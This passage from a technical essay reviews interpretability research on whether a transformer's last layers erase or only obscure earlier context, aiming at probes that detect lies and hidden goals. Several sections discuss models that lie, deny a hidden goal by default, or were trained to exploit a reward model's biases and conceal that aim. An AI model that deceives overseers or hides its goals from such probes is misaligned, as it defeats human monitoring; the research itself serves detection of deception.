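| Extra slots (Monea and colleagues' design) | 2.70 | 4.29 | 3.61 |
| Two-tower | 2.93 | 4.35 | 3.52 |
| Sequential | 2.03 | 4.45 | 3.51 |

When storage and prediction have separate streams, the previous token stays readable to the top of the storage streams but is lost over the later layers of the prediction streams. The top of the ordinary transformer looks much more like a prediction stream. The two stacks in the table have twice as many parameters as the ordinary model, not counting the token tables, but the previous token stayed just as readable in smaller versions that match the ordinary model's size, which had losses of 1.95 and 2.09.

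The models with two stacks also use what they store. Kim switched off the three storage heads that attend most strongly to the previous token, then measured the loss on tokens that the model could have copied from earlier in the text. That loss rose by 0.10 to 0.20 nats, compared with 0.02 or less when control heads were switched off.

Kim's models are small, with at most 327 million parameters in the full comparison, and all of them learned from one collection of web text. For larger models, there is the geometric study by Lombardo and colleagues. They trained a map much like the tuned lens for every layer and picked out the directions on which the map acts most strongly. They then computed how well these directions line up from one layer to the next, as the average cosine of the angles between them. The alignment rises, levels off and falls, which divides the stack into three phases:

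- In roughly the first 20% of depth, the layers set up several candidate tokens at once. The eventual output leads at about 20% of positions when this phase starts and 35% when it ends.
- Up to about 79%, the layers narrow down the candidates.
- The remaining layers make the large updates described earlier, which write the winner.

The jump in Kim's transformer, between 83% and 100% of depth, falls in the last of these phases. But Lombardo and colleagues tracked only information about the next token, so their study doesn't show that input information falls. They also found that, in all three phases, each layer's update is nearly perpendicular to the vector it is added to. So the last layers don't cancel the existing vector as a whole, though they could still cancel a small component of it.

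In their comparison across model sizes, deeper models have a longer middle phase, but the last phase takes up about the same number of layers. A boundary given as a percentage of depth may therefore be too early for a deeper model and too late for a shallower one.

### The training incentive

These measurements fit what one would expect from the way training adjusts a model. During pretraining, the model reads a text and receives a loss at every position $t$, the negative log-probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

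$$\mathcal{L}_t=-\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

Training lowers the sum of these losses, $\mathcal{L}$. The gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to a vector describes how changing that vector would change the total loss. Take the vector $h_{\ell,t}$ after layer $\ell$ at position $t$. Attention never looks ahead, so this vector can't affect the losses at earlier positions, which leaves

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_t}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}+\sum_{t'>t}\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

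The first term comes from the prediction at position $t$, which the vector affects through the residual stream. The sum comes from later predictions, which the vector can affect only through the keys and values that layers $\ell+1$ to $L$ compute at position $t$. Monea and colleagues split the gradient with respect to the model's parameters in the same way.

The sum depends on depth because, as noted for the J-lens, a vector higher in the stack has fewer attention modules above it through which it can affect later positions. In a 12-layer model, the vector after layer 10 supplies the keys and values of layer 11 and, once layer 11 has added its output, those of layer 12. The vector after layer 11 supplies only those of layer 12. The vector after layer 12 supplies none, so the sum there is zero. Layers 11 and 12 are also where the previous token became hard to read in Kim's transformer.

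At the last layer, only the position's own prediction is left to shape the vector. If we leave out the normalization and write $w_v$ for the unembedding's row for token $v$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_t}{\partial h_{L,t}}=\sum_v p(v)\,w_v-w_{x_{t+1}}$$

Training moves the vector in the opposite direction, towards the row for the correct token and away from the average of the rows weighted by the model's probabilities $p$. The context enters this formula only through $p$. If two contexts lead to the same probabilities and the same next token, their final vectors get exactly the same push, which neither preserves nor removes any difference between them.

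The argument explains why the last layers are free to drop context, but something else must cause them to drop it. One possible cause is interference from leftover content. A language model's vocabulary usually has many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so almost any leftover content shifts some token's score. It also makes the vector longer, and the normalization then shrinks the part that favours the right token.

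Information that the output doesn't need seems to survive where there is little interference. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) trained a two-layer transformer whose only output was a single number. Its final 128-dimensional vector still contained earlier inputs and intermediate results that had no bearing on the output.

Kim's results for the extra-slot model also support this. The model doesn't use its top layer's output in the storage slots, and removing the layer's contribution there did not hurt performance. A probe could still recover the previous token from that output fairly well, with a loss of 2.70, so information evidently doesn't disappear just because the model doesn't use it. In the ordinary transformer, where the same vector must also produce a prediction, information about the previous token faded much further.

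The zero at the last layer holds only if the unembedding alone reads the final vector. Some developers train models to predict several tokens ahead, which can lead other components to read that vector too. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, expect such training to change how information is spread across the layers. Reinforcement learning need not change the argument. Its common form multiplies each position's log-probability by a score for how good the answer was, which rescales the terms but leaves the later positions' terms at zero at the last layer.

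### How much later positions read

Deeper layers have fewer routes to later positions, but even near the top those routes could still carry a lot of information. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this in Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school maths problems. They skipped one layer for all tokens up to some point in the text and measured how much this changed the computations at later tokens.

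Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of the stack hardly affected later tokens, except for a few layers at the top. They recorded the largest change over all tokens and problems, so averaging can't have hidden a big effect in a few places. For the current token's prediction, though, the second-half layers mattered about as much as the earlier ones.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, got a similar result by changing the vectors of earlier tokens. They asked 32-layer models questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?" and, at a chosen layer, replaced the vectors for "Italy" with those for "France" from another prompt. The models answered "Paris" when the swap was made below a certain layer, but in the top third of layers it had no effect and they still answered "Rome". On the same questions, replacing all earlier tokens'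 vectors with random ones did no harm in about the top 30% of the layers.

On other tasks, the models kept using the input until later layers. On single-digit sums, a maths model tolerated random vectors only in the top 10% of its layers. On questions about a passage, Mistral-7B was sensitive to every kind of tampering until layer 30. A model that has to check its answer against a long set of instructions might also keep using the input until late layers. If so, the later positions' share of the gradient would stay substantial until near the top.

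### Does training make models prepare for later tokens?

If training gives weight to later predictions, a model could learn to compute things it doesn't need yet. Wu and colleagues call this pre-caching. Their alternative explanation, which they call "breadcrumbs", is that the features most useful for the present prediction also happen to be the most useful later, so the model would compute them even if training ignored later predictions. To distinguish these explanations, they trained models without the sum over later positions, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read earlier positions, but training never adjusts the computation at those positions to improve later predictions.

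On a task designed to require preparation, myopic models did little better than a model that always answers zero. Myopic training did much less harm on ordinary text. A normally trained GPT-2 model reached a loss of 3.28, its myopic counterpart reached 3.40, and a version that couldn't read earlier tokens reached 5.33. Removing the incentive to prepare therefore eliminated only about 6% of the benefit of reading earlier tokens.

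At this scale, later positions mostly read by-products of earlier predictions. Wu and colleagues found that preparation became more important in larger Pythia models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. Today's largest models are far bigger than that and may prepare much more.

If preparing for later tokens and predicting the next one compete for room in the same vector, separating them should improve the model. In Monea and colleagues' largest comparison, with 1.7 billion parameters, the extra slots lowered the loss by 0.068 nats per token. A control model with the same extra computation but no separation lowered it by 0.048, so the separation itself accounts for about 0.02 nats. This suggests that the competition is real but fairly mild.

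When a model lies, information about its aim may persist as a by-product of computing the answer. If the model uses its aim to work out that it should answer "No", the layers that do this work must contain the aim. Keys and values computed from those layers could then carry it to later positions, even if training never rewarded the model for storing it.

### Contexts that share a next token

A test of the gradient argument that is closer to the same-answer pair would group contexts by their next token and compare the spread within each group at every layer. If the argument is right, different contexts that lead to the same next-token prediction should be able to merge in the final vector while staying apart in earlier layers.

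Existing work covers parts of this test. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) groups contexts by next token and defines the spread within each group, but only for top-layer vectors. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compares layers, and found that the average cosine similarity between different prompts' final-token vectors barely changes with depth, staying around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral models and 0.8 in Pythia. This result doesn't rule out merging, because the comparison leaves out the last layer and averages over prompts regardless of next token, so we wouldn't expect most pairs to merge.

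The theory predicts at least partial merging. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) studies a simplified model in which training can set each context's final vector freely, subject to a penalty on large values. As the penalty goes to zero, the vectors for all contexts with the same set of possible next tokens converge to the same direction. In this extreme case of swamping, a shared component grows without limit while the part that encodes each context's own probabilities stays finite, so a reader can still recover the probabilities.

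Merging may also take time to develop. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) tracks last-layer vectors during training in small controlled settings. Contexts with related meanings have similar vectors for a while, before the vectors become grouped by output token.

Shai and colleagues came closest to a controlled test by training small transformers on artificial sequences. One kind of sequence repeats a cycle of three bits. The first two are random, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, so both values of the first bit call for the same next-token prediction. But the first bit is still needed to predict the third. An ideal observer would therefore keep track of 36 states of knowledge, many of which share a next-token prediction.

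Shai and colleagues used linear regression to recover these states from the residual stream. The regression failed on the final layer's vectors but worked well on the vectors of all layers joined. In the joined vectors, the distances between contexts matched the distances between the observer's states closely ($R^2=0.95$), but matched the differences in next-token predictions much less closely ($R^2=0.31$). The regression also worked on the final layer alone for another kind of sequence, in which distances between the observer's states closely track differences in next-token predictions.

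As expected, the final vector kept the distinctions needed to predict the next token and did not clearly keep the others. But the regression for the three-bit sequence also failed on every other single layer, so the experiment doesn't show that a middle layer held information the final layer lost. The vocabularies had only two or three tokens, and a nonlinear reader might have done better. Shai and colleagues note that *Future Lens* (2023) offers some support from real language. It tested how well single vectors predict tokens further ahead, and accuracy was highest in the intermediate layers.

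Almost all these studies track tokens, and the rest track the hidden state of a simple random process. They show that the last layers can drop context, but they don't show that those layers drop a motive. If the two halves of a same-answer pair have identical next-token probabilities, the last layer's gradient doesn't favour keeping their final vectors apart. If the liar gives "No" a probability of 97% and the honest model gives it 99%, the final vectors must differ, but a probe that separates them may be detecting only confidence in the answer.

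A motive can also stay useful for longer than the exact identity of the previous token, which often stops mattering within a sentence. An aim to conceal something can affect every sentence of a reply, so later predictions would keep benefiting from information about it. Because the training loss is summed over those later positions too, training would favour keeping the aim readable in the middle layers for as long as the lie goes on.

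## What the last layers suppress

The gradient argument explains why the last layers can discard context, but not which parts of the network reduce it. Researchers have looked for those parts by damaging or classifying the network's components, and by tracking specific content that a lens shows in the middle layers but that doesn't appear in the answer.

### Four stages of inference

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, measured how much a model's output changed when they either dropped a layer, so that the residual stream passed through unchanged, or swapped two neighbouring layers. They did this at every depth in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

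The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at picking the top token. Dropping or swapping middle layers did little harm, and swapping did less than dropping, which suggests that the order of neighbouring middle layers matters little. Dropping the first layer was catastrophic for every model. The last layers were also sensitive, but the effect varied more by model. Swapping the last two ruined some models' predictions, while GPT-2 models mostly kept theirs. Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements at each depth and proposed four stages.

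| Stage | Rough depth | Proposed work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First few layers | Joins word fragments and neighbouring words into units | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the middle | Builds features that encode meaning | A probe for word meaning improves, while lens predictions stay vague |
| Prediction ensembling | From the middle onwards | Turns features into candidate next tokens | Lens predictions become more confident |
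| Residual sharpening | About the last 10% | Removes irrelevant features and settles the output | Neurons that lower tokens' scores become common |

The probe for word meaning classified whether a word such as "bank" has the same sense in two sentences. Its accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then declined, so meaning was already becoming harder to decode with a linear probe before the final stage.

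To test the sharpening stage, Lad and colleagues ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating a block from the second half of the network made the output more confident, and repeating layers at 80% to 90% depth also improved benchmark scores. This is good evidence that late layers sharpen the prediction, but they could do so by strengthening the winning token rather than by removing features.

Lad and colleagues still called the stages a hypothesis when they published the work at NeurIPS in 2025. They note that the boundaries are approximate and that several stages may overlap within one layer. Later studies also found a change near the output, but Lombardo and colleagues placed its start at about 79% depth and Gurnee and colleagues at 92%.

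### Neurons and heads that lower tokens' scores

An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector $w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation $a$. Leaving out the normalization, this changes the logit of token $v$ by

$$\Delta\text{logit}(v)=a\,(w_v\cdot w_{\text{out}})$$

where $w_v$ is the token's row in the unembedding. For most neurons, these effects are small and spread over the vocabulary. A prediction neuron strongly raises a few tokens, and a suppression neuron strongly lowers a few. Lad and colleagues classified neurons in this way in 16 models. Prediction neurons appeared around the middle of the network and were most common at about 85% depth. In the final layers, suppression neurons outnumbered them. The best of Microsoft's Phi models had about 25% suppression neurons per layer, at least five times the density in GPT-2.

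This classification uses only the neurons' weights, so it shows what a neuron would do if it were active, not how much it matters in a typical forward pass. It also describes effects on tokens, whereas the proposed fourth stage removes features. Suppose the last layers of a lying model lower the score of "Yes" by 5. This makes "No" more likely, but a component that encodes "this is false" along another direction stays in the vector.

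A suppression neuron can even make information easier to read. Lad and colleagues trained probes on the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". The best single-neuron probes used suppression neurons and did about as well as the model itself.

Some attention heads, called copy-suppression heads, can also lower a word's score. They attend to a word from earlier in the text and lower its score if earlier layers already favour repeating it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers suspect copy suppression helps with self-repair, in which later components compensate after someone disables an earlier one. Self-repair makes deletion experiments harder to interpret, because an unchanged answer may mean only that later layers compensated for the deletion.

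### Dilution by a growing vector

In all 16 models, the MLPs' outputs grew towards the last layers. If these updates are nearly perpendicular to the vector they join, as in Lombardo and colleagues' models, the lengths combine as in Pythagoras' theorem,

$$\|h+F\|^2\approx\|h\|^2+\|F\|^2$$

so large late updates make the whole vector longer. The final normalization then scales it back to a standard size, which shrinks everything the earlier layers wrote. If a component has size 1 and the vector grows from length 10 to length 20, the component's effect on every logit halves, although no layer has touched it. Lad and colleagues measured the MLPs' outputs and not the length of the full vector, so their data don't show how strong this dilution is.

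Dilution is a form of swamping, so it doesn't affect a linear probe on the unnormalized vector, but it does affect the model's later layers because they normalize the vector before using it.

### Correction between neighbouring layers

Some layers cancel part of what earlier ones wrote, but this happens mostly before the end of the network. Patrawala and colleagues recorded what each layer added to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens and compared the additions. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, the average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' additions was about −0.2, and for some pairs it reached −0.4. If two additions have the same length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of the first. The additions of layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

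Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of one layer's addition and found that the next layer's correction changed to match. In one set of directions, the next layer removed the addition one for one, and in a smaller set it reinforced the addition. They conclude that each layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones.

This is better evidence of removal than the counts of suppression neurons because it comes from interventions on running models. However, the effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. GPT-2, which has suppression neurons near its last layer, showed no such correction, so the two phenomena are probably separate. For probes, this means that a signal at a single middle layer may be a candidate that the next layer removes. A signal that persists over several layers is more likely to reflect something the model later uses.

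### A "yes" that fades before the answer

None of this work traces a reason through the network. The closest studies give a model an unusual internal state and ask the model about it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) introduced a method in which the researcher adds a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. Lindsey suggests that models may detect an injection through a mechanism that responds when their internal vectors are unusual for the context.

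In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers. They injected a concept at layers 21 to 42 during the first exchange of a conversation, then stopped injecting it and asked about it in the second. Any sign of the injection therefore had to reach the answer through the key-value cache.

By default, the model almost always denied that a concept had been injected, giving "yes" a probability of 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. In the logit lens, the two cases began to differ near layer 48 and differed most around layers 58 to 62, where "yes" approached 100% after an injection. The probability of "yes" then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. In a separate test, the model had to pick the injected concept from a numbered list of nine. The lens's information about the right number peaked at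 layers 61 and 62 and then dropped.

The peak lies at 91% to 97% depth, and in much of that range Claude Sonnet 4.5's readouts have already shifted towards the output. The fading content is thus a candidate answer, "yes", that another answer outranks. It may depend on a record of the injection elsewhere in the network, but the lens doesn't show that record.

The logit lens gives the output the model would produce without the remaining layers, so the experiment shows that the last two layers together turn a likely "yes" into a "no". It doesn't show which component is responsible or whether that component responds to the injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not intervene to find the cause of the drop, but offer several untested explanations, such as training that discourages models from claiming unusual abilities.

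The curves also don't show whether the last layers erase the signal. The probability of "yes" can fall from 99% to 0.3% if the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits shifts by about 10 towards "no". If the last layers applied that shift to every run, the injected runs would still differ from the others by as much as before, and a probe could still separate them. If the last layers removed the signal, the difference would shrink. Comparing the logit gaps of injected and ordinary runs before and after the last three layers would distinguish the two cases.

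The last layers don't always keep the signal from reaching the answer. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one. Adding the document changes the computation at every layer, though, so this result can't show what the last layers do to the signal under the default prompt. The effect also varies by model. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same document cut accuracy from 75% to 38%.

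In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found a similar late drop in two larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. On trials where the models denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in ordinary runs. Injections lowered the ratio on simple questions whose answer is "no", so a general bias towards "yes" can't explain the result. The models may still have registered only that something was odd. When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. At one of the settings where detection worked best, Qwen also claimed, in 29% of trials, to feel as though it had hands.

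In smaller models, a "yes" may be even weaker evidence that the model detected an injection. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that injections made Llama 3.1 8B more inclined to say "yes" to any question, including unrelated ones such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 settings, the shift on the unrelated questions correlated with the shift on the detection question at 0.999.

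Hahami and colleagues also found that the injected vector's component along its original direction decayed over the later layers. The model could still often identify which of five sentences had received the injection. The lens gave the correct answer 28% of the time at layer 4 and 72% at layer 20. Attention had carried the information to the answer position, where it took a different form. A concept that disappears from one direction at one position may therefore still be in use elsewhere.

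### A default "No" from lower down

The best causal evidence about these denials points to layers well below the top. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang et al., 2026) traces Gemma 3 27B's denials to "gate" features that promote "No" by default. Features in earlier layers respond to an injection and switch the gates off. Interventions showed that the MLPs at about 70% depth were necessary and sufficient for detection.

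They then removed a residual-stream direction associated with refusing requests. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Much of the information must therefore have been present when the model denied the injection, but something kept it from changing the answer. The version of Gemma without chat training claimed an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, so the reliable "No" comes from later training. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues consider the gates a plausible counterpart to the late drop in their Qwen model, but they haven't tested whether the same features cause it.

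A model that denies a hidden goal could work similarly. If training has given it a default "No" to questions about hidden goals, the features that produce the "No" may be the same in both halves of a same-answer pair. The halves would then differ in earlier features that represent the goal but do not switch off the default. No one has yet shown this for a hidden goal.

### A trained quirk that the model doesn't report

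*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies behaviours that developers have trained into a model, which are closer to a hidden goal. An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe such behaviours when asked. Shenoy and colleagues trained one adapter on many versions of the same model, each with a different known behaviour, and then applied it to versions that were not used in training.

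They used the logit lens on a copy of Qwen3-14B that they had trained to attach a caution label to every sentence, listing hazards and protective gear. They collected about 1,650 tokens related to this quirk and scored how highly such tokens ranked in the readout at each layer and position. With no adapter, when they asked the model about its behaviour, quirk-related words appeared in the readout at several positions but faded before the final layers, and the model didn't mention the quirk. With a minimal adapter at layer 20 of 40, the words became more prominent, appeared at more positions and, at one generated token, remained prominent through the top layer.

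The fading by itself isn't evidence of erasure. At most positions, the next word of a reply has nothing to do with hazards, and the last layers replace content unrelated to the next word in any readout, as they did with the citrus fruits. The adapter does intervene on the model, but halfway up the network. It may have strengthened the signal enough to survive the last layers, or made the model answer a different kind of question. Either could happen even if the last layers weren't blocking the signal before. The lens analysis also covers only one quirk in one model.

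Another experiment gives better evidence that the information was available. Shenoy and colleagues replaced the adapter with one fixed vector, added at layer 20, and models reported their behaviours 2.4 times as often as without it. The vector is the same for every model, so it can't contain each model's quirk, and most of the specific information must come from the model itself. Some of the gain could come from lucky guesses, since adapters often report behaviours from their training set that a model doesn't have.

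Information about a behaviour may not include the reason for it. Shenoy and colleagues also tested a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model and to hide this aim. With an adapter, it admitted to 16 of 52 specific behaviours, compared with 2 without one, but it never said it was trying to please the reward model. The experiment doesn't show whether the aim was missing from the vectors or whether the adapter failed to make the model report it.

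### A letter count that loses to a habit

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, make the most explicit claim that late layers suppress a correct answer. They gave Llama, Qwen and Gemma models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with the right answers split evenly among 1, 2 and 3. The models did about as well as random guessing. Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1", while Llama models spread their answers fairly evenly.

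Linear probes did much better, recovering the count at the last token of the word with more than 80% accuracy in most layers, even when the model answered incorrectly. Datta and colleagues tested the probes on words they had not seen in training, which rules out simple memorization. But they trained a separate probe for each letter, so the probes may have computed the count from the word's spelling instead of reading a count the model had already computed. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was also lower at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to produce the number, so some of the information was missing or harder to read there regardless of what the last layers did.

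Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to track the probability of the model's eventual answer minus that of the correct one in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer raised the probability of "1" by about 30 percentage points. In Llama 3.2 3B, it favoured the eventual answer by about 7 points, and nearly all the effect came from the final MLP.

This gap was computed only on prompts that the model got wrong, where the wrong answer has to win by the end. The gap also grows if the wrong answer gains probability while the correct count loses none. If the wrong answer rises from 30% to 60% and the correct count stays at 20%, the measure reports 30 points of suppression. The result is therefore at least as consistent with a final layer that amplifies a habit as with one that detects and suppresses the correct count.

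Datta and colleagues also ran a causal test, using activation patching. They copied components from a run on one prompt into a run on another with a different word or letter, and scored how far this restored the first prompt's correct answer:

$$R=\frac{d_2'-d_2}{d_1-d_2}$$

The lead of the first prompt's correct count is its logit minus the average logit of its main rivals. Here $d_1$ and $d_2$ are that lead in the first and second runs, and $d_2'$ is the lead in the second run after the copying. A negative $R$ means the copied component worked against the correct answer. One late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B scored between about −10% and −15%. Datta and colleagues say this method isolates suppression less precisely than the lens does. The two analyses also cover different cases, because the patching experiment used only prompts on which the model already favoured the correct count.

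A more direct test would be to delete the final MLP and compare accuracy on words with one, two and three occurrences of the letter. If the MLP only favours "1", deleting it should raise accuracy on words with two or three occurrences and lower it on words with one. If it suppresses correct counts in general, accuracy should improve on all three.

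## Whether the reason is erased or only harder to read

Lenses and simple probes fail to recover earlier content in the last layers, but both can fail even when the vector still contains it. Of the four senses of "discarded", erasure is the closest to being ruled out mathematically, at least for anything the prompt text determines.

### Distinct prompts give distinct vectors

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost surely give different final vectors at the last token. A map with this property is called injective. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the model's random starting parameters. The theorem assumes that:

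- the model is a standard transformer with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length;
- every component is real-analytic, which means that a power series gives its exact value near any point (softmax, the usual normalization and smooth activation functions qualify, but rounding doesn't);
- the starting parameters come from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, and training takes a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

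The proof takes two prompts $s$ and $s'$ and treats the distance between their final vectors $r$ as a function of the parameters $\theta$:

$$g(\theta)=\|r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\|^2$$

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, a nonzero polynomial in one variable has finitely many zeros, so a random draw from a bell curve has probability zero of landing exactly on one. To show that $g$ isn't zero everywhere, we only need one setting of the parameters that separates the prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token, a network that passes that token's input vector through unchanged separates them. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy the first token that differs.

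There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the parameters that make at least one pair collide still have zero total volume. Training doesn't change this, because a gradient step can stretch or fold parameter space but can't map a region with volume onto a set with none.

Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, applies the same argument to each layer separately. Von Strauss also notes that the guarantee holds for an idealized model with real-valued parameters. It does not cover training with clipped gradients or low-precision updates, both of which are common in practice.

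The theorem applies to prompts run through the same weights, so it covers a same-answer pair in which one model answers two prompts, such as one that instructs it to lie and one that doesn't. It doesn't cover a pair in which two models answer the same prompt, such as the Bird Labs model and a version without that training.

Where the theorem applies, it rules out erasure in the strict sense. A reader with unlimited computing power could recover the prompt from the final vector, run the model again and inspect any middle layer, because everything a model computes follows from its weights and the text so far. But a developer monitoring the model usually has the prompt already and could rerun the model without recovering it. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that if a probe fails, the cause is not missing information. That is right under their assumptions, but it gives no reason to expect a practical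 probe to succeed.

### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that were identical at any layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 apart halfway through the layers and 0.620 apart after the last. In GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, they then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no collisions.

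Von Strauss found that in Llama 3 and Qwen models, the distances between prompts' vectors grow with depth mostly because the vectors get longer. Relative to the vectors' average length, the separation between the prompts that are hardest to tell apart stays roughly flat, so the growing distances aren't good evidence that late layers separate prompts better than early ones.

### Getting the prompt back

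Nikolaou and colleagues turned the theorem into an algorithm called SIPIT, which recovers a prompt from the vectors at one layer. It needs the model's weights and the vector at every position, not just the last. Starting with the first token, it runs the model on candidates from the vocabulary until one reproduces the observed vector, then moves to the next position with the recovered tokens as context. For a prompt of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, it needs at most $T\times V$ trials, and it uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. In a test on GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

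Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a slower variant that shows where such a search fails. At each position, they adjusted an artificial input vector by gradient descent until the model's last-layer vector matched the observed one, and only then looked for a real token near the artificial vector. This method exactly recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts to GPT-2 Small, and 97.5% with twice as many steps and five times as many candidate tokens.

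Most errors were on very common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the input vectors of these tokens lie close together, so a tiny error in the search leads to the wrong token. The information was still available, but the weaker search could not tell such close vectors apart.

Recovering text from a single vector is much harder. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient exact method for future work. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter that translates one last-token vector into input for a second language model, which is used to reconstruct the original text. It recovered roughly half the words in 16-token Wikipedia passages. Performance collapsed when they trained the adapter on randomly mismatched vectors and texts, so the second model wasn't just guessing plausible sentences. With Llama 3.1 8B, the word-overlap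 score fell from about 0.60 for 8-token passages to 0.36 for 64-token ones, but the general topic was recovered much better than the wording.

Even the output probabilities reveal a lot about the prompt. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a model to reconstruct prompts of up to 64 tokens from one next-token distribution of Llama 2 7B. It recovered 27% of the prompts exactly. For the chat version of Llama 2 the figure was 23%, while an otherwise similar system that saw only the text of the reply recovered none.

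Much of the information about the earlier text is in the probabilities of tokens that the model would almost never produce. Morris and colleagues replaced one word near the start of a text with a synonym and compared the next-token distributions later in the text. The most likely tokens barely changed, but many of the bits that store the probabilities still differed. Their reconstructions of the text were also poor unless they used almost the whole distribution.

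### Why a probe can still fail

The theorem excludes exact ties, but computers store numbers with limited precision, and two vectors may be closer together than that precision can resolve. Suppose we round every coordinate to the nearest multiple of $\delta$. Each coordinate moves by at most $\delta/2$, so a vector with $d$ coordinates moves by at most $\sqrt d\,\delta/2$. Two vectors at distance $m$ are therefore sure to stay distinct if

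$$\delta<\frac{m}{\sqrt d}$$

Von Strauss tested this by rounding the stored vectors of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Rounding to 8 bits per coordinate produced no collisions, but rounding to 4 bits gave 1,713 pairs of prompts identical vectors, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in 4-bit models, but they rounded the weights, not the vectors.

Some prompts produce final vectors that are very close together, even without artificial rounding. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 7B how many ones a sequence contained, and compared sequences that differed by a single extra "1". At around 50 digits, the difference between the final vectors was close to the limit of machine precision. They proved that, under some assumptions about how the model encodes position, this difference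 shrinks towards zero as such sequences grow. Lies rarely depend on counting identical digits, but the example shows that a model can satisfy the theorem and still be unable to act on a difference.

Even when the precision is ample, the reader may be too weak. Xu and colleagues' usable information, defined earlier, measures how much seeing the vector lowers the loss of the best reader in a given family. Suppose lies and honest answers are equally common, so guessing without the vector has a loss of $\log 2\approx0.693$ nats. The readers are linear probes whose weight vector has length at most 1, a cap that stands in for the usual penalty on large weights. If a middle layer places lies at $+4$ and honest answers at $-4$ along some direction, the best such probe has a loss of $\log(1+e^{-4})\approx0.018$, so the usable information is 0.675 nats. If a late layer places them at $+0.2$ and $-0.2$,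 the loss is $\log(1+e^{-0.2})\approx0.598$ and the usable information is 0.095 nats. Shannon's mutual information is 0.693 nats in both layers, because the vector fully determines whether the answer is a lie in each.

A stronger reader is less likely to miss something but needs more data. Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the error of an estimate from $N$ examples, in which one part shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ and another is larger for richer families of readers. Zhao and colleagues trained on 640,000 passages, and their reconstructions improved steadily as they added data. A researcher with a few hundred labelled lies can't train a reader of that kind, so failing to find the reason with such a dataset is weak evidence that the reason is gone.

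### What a probe on the final vector can know

For the last layer, we can work out exactly what a probe has access to. Let $z=\mathrm{LN}(h_L)$ be the normalized final vector, $V$ the vocabulary size and $\mathbf 1$ a vector of $V$ ones. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

$$\log p=W_U z-c\,\mathbf 1$$

where $c$ is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. It varies between contexts but is the same for every token. To remove it, we subtract the average log-probability from each entry, which amounts to multiplying by $C=I-\frac1V\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$:

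$$C\log p=C\,W_U z$$
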